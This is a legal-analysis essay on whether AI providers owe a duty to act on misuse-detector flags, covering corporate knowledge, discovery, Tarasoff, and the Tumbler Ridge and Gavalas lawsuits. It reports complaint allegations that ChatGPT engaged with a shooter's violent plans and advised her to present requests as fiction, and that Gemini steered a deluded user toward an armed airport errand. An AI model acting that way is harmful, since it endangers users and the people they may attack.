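To count an unread alert as a company's knowledge, a court would have to accept that the company can know what its software detected even if no employee does. The nearest appellate decision is *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails matched images that a Google employee had previously classified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported them without anyone opening his files, and a police agent then opened them without a warrant. Police may generally repeat a private party's search, but they may not go beyond it. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent had gone beyond Google's search, because Google's report gave only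 a category label, while the agent learned what the images showed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had earlier allowed police to open files after a hash match, reasoning that a match leaves almost no doubt about the contents. The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth on this point in 2024.

*Wilson* is about police searches, so it applies to negligence only by analogy. The provider could argue that if an almost infallible match does not count as seeing an image, a classifier score that is usually wrong cannot count as understanding a plan. The survivors could reply that a court can stop police from opening a file and still hold a company liable for ignoring it. The agency rules favour the provider. They impute an agent's knowledge to the company, but a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and on this view a classifier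 is not an agent.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, thinks this lets companies shed liability by replacing employees with algorithms. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that the law must sometimes treat corporations as if they know information stored on their servers. He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's mind if he always carries it, routinely consults it and trusts its contents. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes another solution. If a corporation substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it, the corporation would be liable for the algorithm's harms as it would be for those of a human employee.

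A misuse detector easily meets the test of control and benefit. But even if a court accepted Diamantis's argument and treated the detector as a junior employee, that employee could be said to know only that the conversation resembles a plan, not that the user has one, because more than 99.9% of its warnings are false. Clark and Chalmers's condition of trust also matters. A provider that closes accounts automatically whenever the score is high relies on the detector much as the man in their example relies on his notebook, whereas one that sends every flag to a person for checking has chosen not to rely on it.

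Two other approaches focus on the people behind the software. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), B2C2's trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the Quoine exchange. Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, and he had not known. The developers of a misuse detector likewise know nothing about the gunman, though they may know exactly how often their detector is wrong. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's behaviour as evidence of human fault, without making the system a legal person. It treats the system's capacity for prediction as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. On this approach, the alert would help show what the provider's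 staff could have foreseen, and nobody would need to decide whether a classifier can have knowledge.

### From an unread alert to an overruled warning

How much the provider knew depends largely on how far the alert got within the company. The table is based on the assumption that courts will keep to the orthodox view that only people can know things.

| What happened to the flag | Actual knowledge | Reason to know | Should have known (constructive knowledge) |
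|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody read it | No | Probably not | Only if the provider had a duty to look and a careful look would have revealed the plan |
| Nobody read any of several flags on the account | No | Arguable if staff could see that the flags were accumulating | Easier to show, because a careful company would probably look at such accounts first |
| A reviewer read it and closed the file | Of the messages, but not necessarily of the plan | Yes, if a reasonable reviewer would have inferred the plan | Yes, if the plan was apparent or further checks would have revealed it |
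| A reviewer recommended action and managers refused | Of the warning and its grounds, but of the plan only if someone recognised it | Likely, if the grounds were good | Likely, for the same reason |

Even if a court accepts that a company "has" whatever is on its servers, an unread alert does not meet the "reason to know" test. At the assumed odds of one in 1,100, no reasonable person would infer that the man was planning an attack, or act as if he were. A reasonable person might still think the alert worth taking five minutes to read, but only the "should have known" standard could require the provider to read it.

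Under that standard, low precision is a weaker defence than it seems. Precision measures how likely an alert is to be correct before anyone opens it, but the survivors would ask what a careful reviewer would have found on opening it. If the man had named his workplace and a date, the answer would depend little on whether the next thousand alerts were about crime novels. Low precision would matter mainly to whether reasonable care required anyone to open his alert.

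Repeated alerts can be much stronger evidence than a single alert, depending on how independent they are. If each alert were independent, a second would raise the odds that the man was a planner, on the assumed figures, from one in 1,100 to nearly even, and a third would make it almost certain. But alerts on one account are rarely independent. A novelist who spends a month on a murder scene can set off the same detector every evening for the same innocent reason. Suppose that half of the 90 flagged planners receive ten or more alerts in a month, and that 1% of the 100,000 flagged innocent users do. Those accounts would belong to 45 planners and 1,000 other people, so about 4% of them would be dangerous. That is nearly 50 times the precision of a single alert and ample reason to read those accounts first, but it is well short of the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires for wilful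 blindness. Alerts from different detectors, or messages that move from anger to weapons to a location, would be much stronger evidence than repetition alone.

Once a reviewer has read the conversations, the company has actual knowledge of what the user wrote. Lior, in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), calls the case against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting relatively straightforward because classifiers had flagged the attacker's account and people had reviewed it. She is right that the company knew about the messages, but it is less clear whether the reviewers knew of a plan, and Lior stresses that even trained psychotherapists have trouble predicting violence. "Reason to know" is the best standard here because it depends on what someone with the reviewer's training would have inferred from the messages. Jurors who know about the shooting will find that inference easier to make than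 the reviewer did.

If managers overrule a reviewer who wants to call the police, they can't later claim they didn't know about the danger she described, but they can still say they honestly disagreed with her. Their best evidence would be reasons written down at the time and a record of how earlier recommendations turned out, since reviewers also make mistakes. If they agreed that the danger was serious but refused because a police report would be bad publicity, that would come close to recklessness or worse. Their rank also matters. California allows punitive damages against a corporation for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for example by approving the conduct, so a refusal by an executive can cost the company far more than the same refusal by a team leader.

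### Thirty-eight flags in *Gavalas v. Google*

A lawsuit against Google raises the question of repeated flags. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, came to believe that Google's Gemini chatbot was a conscious being and his wife. In late September 2025, according to the complaint, he went to a cargo hub at Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck that Gemini had told him about, but no truck came. He died by suicide on October 2. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent, Alphabet, in federal court in California on March 4, 2026.

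According to Lior, the complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted or suspended it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes these as "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence. Yet the complaint also alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and no human ever intervened (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Both allegations can be true if the flags only labelled a message's topic and triggered no action. In that case, the 38 flags might be weaker evidence of danger than their number suggests, but better evidence that Google had built a warning system without connecting it to anyone who could act. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, has said it is unclear whether the most alarming conversations were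 ever flagged to human reviewers (separate Fortune report, 2026).

Which standard the family can meet depends on whether a reviewer saw the conversations. If none did, Google had no actual knowledge of them under the orthodox view, and the family would have to argue that more than one flag a day obliged it to look. If a reviewer did see them, the case concerns what that person should have inferred.

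Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Beck, a reporter for the news site Court Watch, writes that Google repeated the point about referrals in its motion to dismiss and also said that Gemini had once tried to end the conversation for his safety. This defence may help Google show that it took precautions, but it also gives the family evidence that the software repeatedly detected his distress. On Diamantis's theory, that would bring Google closer to knowing of it.

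Google filed its motion to dismiss in mid-May 2026, and the judge had not ruled when Beck wrote about it soon afterwards. The reported arguments have little to do with the flags. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google contends that the claims are really about the chatbot's output, which would raise difficult free-speech questions. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports the related argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability law. A ruling either way could therefore leave the meaning of the 38 flags undecided. Even a defeat for Google would not establish that the flags existed or what they meant, because a judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true.

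### What error rates prove

Low precision protects a provider on a single alert but works against it across the whole queue. Suppose a provider has measured its detector's precision at one in a thousand and has 10,000 unread alerts. Each alert is almost certainly false, but the queue should contain about ten true ones. If the alerts are independent, the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000. Managers who have seen the measurement therefore know with near certainty that some of the people in the queue are dangerous, though not which ones.

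Knowing that some alerts are correct, but not which ones, is general knowledge, and some areas of law require more, as *Tiffany v. eBay* shows. In negligence, general knowledge still helps a plaintiff because it makes an attack by some user foreseeable and bears on how many reviewers a careful company would employ. A provider that defends itself by telling the jury that only one alert in a thousand is correct has to explain what it did about the correct alerts.

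Courts have long accepted a company's own tests as proof of general knowledge. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and managers went ahead with the design anyway. At an AI company, the equivalent evidence would be safety evaluations. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit that the centre helped file in November 2026 for a 13-year-old girl, whom Gemini allegedly helped to plan her suicide. The complaint alleges that Google executives knew the Gemini model released in December 2025 was the company's most dangerous yet and rushed it out to gain on competitors. If the girl's lawyers prove that, they will have shown knowledge about the product, which can support a claim over its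 design or the lack of a warning even if her account was never flagged.

### How internal records reach court

Plaintiffs usually see a company's records only through discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. Judges often delay discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss, so plaintiffs must first describe what the company knew without seeing its files. Federal rules let them allege knowledge in general terms, but the allegation must still be plausible. In May 2025, a federal court let claims against Google and the developer of the Character.AI chatbot service go ahead in a Florida suit over the death of a teenager who used the service, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the plaintiff.

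In the copyright litigation that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The survivors would ask for much less: the gunman's conversations, the scores, the record of who opened what and when, the reviewers' instructions, and the provider's tests of its detector. They could also require the provider to prepare a witness to testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization". An unread alert is "reasonably available", so the witness might have to testify about it even though nobody at the company had known of it.

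Staff messages are often the most damaging evidence because they show what people believed. The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements made outside court, but an employee's message about their own work is admissible against the employer. A jury could therefore see a reviewer's complaint that nobody had looked at the violence queue for weeks. The dispute could then shift from what a careful company would have noticed to what this company had noticed.

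The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that map coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, because a program, not a person, had produced them. The same reasoning would probably admit a classifier's score if someone showed that the classifier worked reliably. Jurors might then take a score of 0.97 to mean a 97% chance that the flagged user was dangerous, when the real chance might be one in 1,100. The provider would need an expert to explain the base rate.

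Attorney-client privilege lets a provider withhold what its employees tell the company's lawyers in order to get legal advice, so it may ask its lawyers to commission an audit of the detector. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts, so emailing the detector's error rate to a lawyer does not make the rate itself privileged.

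A company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. For the provider, that duty would probably begin on the day it connected the gunman to an account, and deleting records on an ordinary schedule before then normally carries no penalty. If the provider later loses electronic records that it can't replace, federal judges can order measures to cure the harm to the other side, but they may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the provider meant to deprive its opponent of them. The survivors could not use improvements made after the attack, such as a lower threshold adopted a week later, to prove that the provider had been careless, though they could use them to show that such improvements were feasible if the provider denied it.

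## Whether a provider owes a duty to people its users harm

Suppose the records show that a reviewer read the gunman's conversations and realised what he was planning. The two survivors could still lose, because American law does not generally require people to prevent someone else's crime, even one they know is coming. A man who overhears a murder plot in a café and does nothing has behaved badly, but the victim's family can't sue him for it.

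Under section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who realises, or should realise, that someone needs help has no duty to give it for that reason alone. Under section 315, there is no duty to control a third person's conduct to prevent harm to someone else without a special relationship with either of them. Knowledge therefore matters only once a duty exists, or where an exception to these rules makes knowledge one of the conditions for a duty.

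### Exceptions to the no-duty rule

Most of the recognised special relationships involve someone who has charge of a dangerous person or responsibility for a vulnerable one. A secure hospital must take care to control a patient whom it knows, or should know, to be violent, and a school must take care to protect its pupils. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities must use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, after a student with a history of delusions stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. The court looked for a relationship in which one party depends on the other, and the other has control. The two survivors did not depend on the provider and may never have used its product. Their lawyers would have to rely on its relationship with the gunman. The provider had complete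 control over his account but almost no control over him, since it could not detain him, take his gun or make him see a doctor.

The same court had refused to find a special relationship in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counselled a suicidal young man who later killed himself, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that the pastors had no such duty, and that foreseeing harm or knowing of a danger does not in itself create a special relationship. A provider whose users confide in a chatbot would cite that case.

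Plaintiffs don't need a special relationship if the defendant helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced a car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had foreseeably encouraged the race. Courts have been less willing to find a duty when the defendant merely supplied a general-purpose tool. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a social networking site. The Ninth Circuit held that the site's operator owed him no duty, since the site's recommendations and notifications worked the same way for every subject and had not created the risk.

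A chatbot falls somewhere between the radio station and the website. It writes its own replies, so it is hardly neutral, but it may do nothing to encourage an attack. Whether this exception applies depends on what the model wrote to the gunman. The flag would matter mainly as evidence that the provider could have foreseen the harm.

Negligent entrustment, such as lending a car to a drunk friend, is a narrower form of risk creation. Under section 390 of the Restatement, the supplier must know or have reason to know that the recipient is likely to use the thing dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a woman could sue a shop that had sold a rifle to her very drunk former boyfriend, who used it to shoot her. A provider resembles a supplier who hands over the thing every day, and unlike a gun shop that learns of the danger after the sale, it can close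 an account in seconds. But section 390 concerns physical objects, and somebody else supplied the gun that injured the survivors. The "reason to know" standard would not oblige the provider to open the alert either.

The remaining exception concerns people who volunteer to protect others and do it badly. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but the US Supreme Court held that once it did so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it had gone out. Section 324A of the Restatement extends this principle to third parties. It applies to someone who carelessly performs a service for another that he should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. The injured third person must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty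 that someone else owed to the victim, or that the harm came from reliance on the service.

Misuse monitoring looks like such a service, especially if the provider advertises that it watches for threats and tells the police, but the extra conditions are hard to meet. Courts usually compare the careless service with no service at all, and by that comparison a provider that overlooks an alert has not made the survivors worse off. The survivors also did not rely on monitoring they had never heard of. They would have a better claim if the gunman's sister had seen his conversations and kept quiet because she assumed the company would report him. Even then, the duty would extend only as far as the service the provider took on, so a provider that promised to report imminent and credible threats would not have to find everyone who is planning violence.

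### *Tarasoff* and its limits

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. According to her parents' lawsuit, the psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

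In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can support a duty to the patient's victim. The duty arises when the therapist determines, or under the standards of the profession should determine, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, for example by warning her or calling the police.

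"Determines" requires an actual judgment that the patient is dangerous, while "should determine" requires only constructive knowledge. Justice Stanley Mosk accepted only the "determines" half, writing that the rest of the test would take the law "from the world of reality into the wonderland of clairvoyance". The majority had tried to address that concern by requiring only the skill of an ordinary practitioner and saying that a prediction that proves wrong is not necessarily negligent. Poddar's psychologist had predicted the violence, so the court did not need to apply the "should determine" half to the facts.

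The court held that the campus police, unlike the therapist, owed Tarasoff no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, even though they also knew of the threat and had detained him. A provider that reads a threat and closes the account can argue that it is in the officers' position rather than the therapist's.

California then narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child and a warning to a whole neighbourhood would have been of little use. A 1985 statute narrowed it further for psychotherapists by protecting them from liability for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless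 the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Lior explains that therapists who face such a threat can discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that the threat may reach the therapist through the patient's family. It also described the duty as arising only after the therapist has judged the threat credible, which removes most of the "should determine" part of the standard.

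Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect on therapists, 17 that only permit them to act, and four that have recognised neither. Washington's Supreme Court took one of the broadest views in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), holding that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never threatened by name.

### The Tumbler Ridge litigation

Lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, will probably produce the first important ruling on whether these duties bind an AI provider. This account of the events comes largely from OpenAI's statements. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated safeguards flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers read the conversations. The company discussed telling the police but decided against it and banned the account. She opened another. On February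 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI wrote to Canadian officials on February 26 that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was then its threshold for a police referral. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the company said it found information tied to another account after the shooter's identity became public and gave it to the police. The company also said it had made its referral criteria more flexible and was improving its detection of people who return after a ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

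Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman. British Columbia announced its own suit on September 21, 2026. The cases are in federal court in California, and no court has found any of the disputed allegations to be true.

The main negligence theory is that OpenAI should have called the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. If these allegations are true, the case closely resembles *Tarasoff*, where a superior allegedly overruled the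 psychologist. The families could also rely on what OpenAI's own staff had concluded instead of having to show what the staff should have concluded.

"One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to the province's filing, quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). In the California case *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a customer ran from one bar to another to report that a man was threatening someone's life. The bartender would neither call the police nor let him use the phone, and the gunman killed his victim. A state appeals court held that the bartender did not have to make the call himself but did have to let the customer make it. OpenAI's managers decided what their own company would do and did not obstruct an outsider, and the no-duty rule normally protects that kind of decision.

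The complaints also support the argument that OpenAI carelessly carried out a safety measure it had chosen to adopt, because its ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off the service. Stacey alleges that ChatGPT kept engaging with Van Rootselaar's violent plans and advised her to present such requests as fiction, which would amount to creating the risk. The province says that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" while failing to enforce its protections. That helps to show that the company undertook to protect the public, though the plaintiffs would still need to show increased risk or reliance. The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim separate from negligence that generally requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance.

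OpenAI responded to the allegations with a motion to dismiss filed in early December. EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describe the motion. Johnson's *Barbie with a body count* (2026) describes the conversations quoted in the newly unsealed complaints.

| Point in dispute | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Why it did not call the police | Concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision | Its valuation, public image and plans to sell shares played no part, and Altman was not involved |
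| How ChatGPT responded | It encouraged her fantasies and told her that it would not call the police | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and the plaintiffs quote selectively |
| Updates to ChatGPT in fall 2025 | They made violent content easier to get | She disliked them and said she would use another AI model, and her use then fell by more than 90% |
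| Whom she threatened | She discussed attacking a shopping mall and a high-rise, and her last conversation had the title "School Shooting Timing" | More than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff |

The refusals help OpenAI argue that the model did not create the risk. But 1,800 refusals to one user are also a pattern, and the plaintiffs will ask why that pattern did not prompt another review. The fall in her use helps OpenAI mainly on causation, by suggesting that she could have got similar help elsewhere.

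OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. That wording is closer to the 1985 statute than to the 1976 Tarasoff decision, which concerned a serious danger to a foreseeable victim. Neither requires the danger to be imminent, but OpenAI's threshold for police referrals did. When Poddar, the patient in the 1976 case, made his threat, Tarasoff was in Brazil, and he killed her about two months later. A reviewer looking for imminent planning might have closed his file as well. OpenAI can reply that its threshold was a company policy, and that having a policy does not create a legal duty.

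The lack of identifiable victims is a more serious obstacle for the families. Talk of attacking a mall does not identify the pupils of a school in another place, so *Thompson* would probably defeat a claim that OpenAI should have warned them. It is a weaker defence against a claim that OpenAI should have told the police. The court in *Thompson* worried that warning a whole neighbourhood would achieve little, but police don't need to know the target to visit a person who is talking about mass murder. A court could still refuse to impose a duty because it does not want companies to be liable to everyone a user might shoot.

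OpenAI also says the cases belong in British Columbia. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American judge may dismiss a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health services, firearms rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, responded that the decision not to report took place in the United States. The company is also asking a British Columbia court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

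Where the case is heard could affect the evidence and the damages. British Columbia's Apology Act bars plaintiffs from using an apology to prove fault, while a federal court in the United States would probably admit Altman's letter as a statement by an opposing party. Canadian law also caps damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court of Canada set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and it has risen with inflation since.

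On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to seal the chat logs that outweighed the public's right of access. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called a blanket request to seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, including for guidance on weapons and explosives, and ordered the release of the court filings on December 8. The complete logs remain subject to further argument over sealing.

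The order's treatment of the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, may matter to the question of duty. OpenAI had argued that the Act required secrecy, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that federal privacy law prevented it from reporting to the police. Even if the Act does apply, it has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Corley also described ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems as "a central issue", which suggests that she does not see the cases as only about a failure to report. She has not ruled on duty or liability. A hearing on the motion to dismiss is scheduled for February 11, 2027.

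### The Florida State University suit

OpenAI has given a different answer to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. It says it could not have known what the user intended. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the company can't claim it never saw the warning signs, because reviewers read them eight months before the attack. If OpenAI is right about Florida, the plaintiffs there can't argue that it had determined the user was dangerous. They have to show that careful monitoring would have revealed the plan, or that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely.

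The argument about monitoring depends on a "should have known" duty, which Florida courts have been reluctant to impose. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because it doubted that psychiatrists can foresee violence. The legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police, but that law does not cover software companies. The argument about ChatGPT's answers may be more likely to succeed, because the Florida Supreme Court stated in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992) that defendants owe a duty wherever their own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade the court that answering questions, perhaps with information available elsewhere, created such a risk.

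### Whether courts should extend *Tarasoff*

Lior thinks courts should recognise a limited duty for AI companies to protect or warn. She reads *Tarasoff* as imposing a duty on someone with special knowledge of the danger posed by a person for whom they bear a particular responsibility, and she thinks that reasoning can extend to new relationships. She would confine the duty to interactions that automated systems flag as potentially dangerous, and she is open to including users who may harm themselves. A company might meet this duty by restricting the user's access or, in extreme cases, alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. The approach would also let courts apply ordinary negligence law without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

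She argues that the duty would be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because therapists must break a professional confidence to warn anyone and norms of confidentiality are weaker for software. That is true legally, but many users tell a chatbot things they would tell a therapist and expect nobody to read them. Weak confidentiality also removes only an objection to the duty, and the reason for imposing one has to come from the relationship between the company and the user.

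Several features of that relationship support a duty. The provider designs and sells a product that invites people to confide in it, keeps an exact record of what they say, and can end their access. Sometimes only the provider and the user will have any information about the plan. A telephone call takes the provider little effort, and the harm may be a death.

But the comparison with therapists is weak in other respects. A therapist accepts a patient, meets him repeatedly and can ask what he means, while a reviewer has a transcript from a stranger. The "should determine" test also depends on professional standards that a court can consult, and none are settled for reviewing chatbot conversations. Lior acknowledges that chatbot moderators may lack the expertise to predict violence. In many cases, no particular person is under threat. Lior also worries about privacy because a therapist sees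 a limited number of patients while an AI company holds the private conversations of millions, and a broad duty could encourage surveillance.

Her use of flags limits the duty less than it appears to. On the assumed figures, a duty to protect somebody from every flagged user would make the company investigate or act against about 1,100 innocent people for each planner. The duty would be far more manageable if it began when a trained reviewer concluded that a user posed a serious danger. That is roughly Mosk's version of *Tarasoff*, and it would cover the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if their allegations about the staff recommendation are true.

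It would not help the two survivors of the workplace shooting, because nobody opened the alert in their case. They need a duty to look, which is a much larger step because it would require a company to search for dangerous people among its customers. Without that duty, companies might benefit from leaving alerts unopened. Lior recognises that a broad duty could also discourage monitoring, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness.

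In California, finding a special relationship would not by itself establish a duty. Under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the court must then ask whether policy reasons justify limiting the duty, such as the burden on defendants, the closeness of the connection between their conduct and the injury, and the likely effect on future harm. The 1985 statute will weigh heavily at that stage. It protects psychotherapists, not AI companies, so OpenAI can't invoke it directly, but a judge may hesitate to require more of a chatbot company than the legislature requires of a psychiatrist who has examined the patient. Corley, like other federal judges who are unsure about state law, could put the question to the California Supreme Court.

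### Duty in Canadian and English law

If the Tumbler Ridge cases move to British Columbia, or if Corley keeps them but decides that British Columbia law applies, the analysis of duty will change. The Supreme Court of Canada has never decided whether to follow *Tarasoff*, and British Columbia has no equivalent of California's 1985 statute. For a new kind of claim, Canadian courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close and direct enough (proximity), and whether wider policy concerns, such as unlimited liability, count against a duty.

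*Cooper v. Hobart* (2001), which established the modern form of the test, came from British Columbia. Investors said the province's regulator of mortgage brokers had waited too long to suspend a broker who was misusing their money. The Supreme Court held that the regulator owed them no duty, even though it had information about the broker and the power to stop him, because its duties were to the public as a whole. OpenAI could argue that its relationship with the pupils of Tumbler Ridge was even more distant. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI, unlike a public regulator, is a business that profits from the user.

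*Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) gives them some support on that point. A guest had driven home drunk from a private party and paralysed a teenager in another car. The Supreme Court of Canada held that his hosts owed her no duty, but described situations in which the law does require people to act. One involves businesses with implied responsibilities to the public, such as taverns, which owe a duty to other road users because they profit from serving alcohol and can monitor how much each customer drinks. An AI provider also profits from use of its product, and monitors that use much more closely than a bartender monitors customers. The comparison is imperfect because alcohol makes the driver dangerous, while the provider may only have received messages from someone who was already dangerous.

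Foreseeability would probably be easier to establish than proximity. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), a garage left cars unlocked with the keys inside, and a teenager was badly injured in a crash after his friend stole one. The Supreme Court found no duty because the evidence showed that theft was foreseeable, but not that injury from the thief's dangerous driving was. OpenAI's reviewers read messages about gun violence, so injury was much closer to the risk they saw.

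*Smith v. Jones* (1999) may be the most useful comparison on proximity, although it did not concern negligence. A man accused of assault told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kill sex workers in one area of Vancouver. The Supreme Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this despite legal privilege because an identifiable group faced a clear, serious and imminent danger. The decision helps plaintiffs because the court accepted a group in place of a named victim, but it also helps OpenAI because the court treated imminence as important and permitted disclosure without requiring it.

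English courts would probably be less receptive to such a duty. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), a man who had received psychiatric treatment abducted and killed a four-year-old girl, and her mother sued the health authority. The Court of Appeal held that the authority owed no duty, because nobody could have identified the girl as his victim beforehand.

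## What reasonable care requires of an unreliable detector

If a court decided that the provider owed the two survivors a duty to look for danger as well as act on it, the survivors would then have to prove breach. They would need to persuade a jury that a reasonably careful company would have opened the alert on the gunman's account, even though it was among about 100,000 others, nearly all of them false.

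### The Hand formula

American lawyers often begin with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge broke away from a pier in New York harbour after men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

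Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should share the loss because it had left the barge unattended. He reasoned that the care an owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. He thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. But he refused to lay down a general rule, because the danger changes with the weather and the traffic, and because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

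Few precautions work every time, so a court has to weigh a precaution's burden against the part of the expected loss that it would remove. The burden also includes harm the precaution does to other people. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main tort rule for general-purpose AI models, partly because it is more sensitive than its rivals to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. For misuse detection, a court should therefore count the distress of an innocent user whom the police visit, as well as the reviewer's wages.

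Judges rarely give juries the Hand formula, and usually ask instead what a reasonably careful person would have done. Hand himself wrote in 1949 that the burden was the only one of the formula's three quantities that could ever be estimated numerically, and that often even it could not. The formula still helps identify which facts ought to matter.

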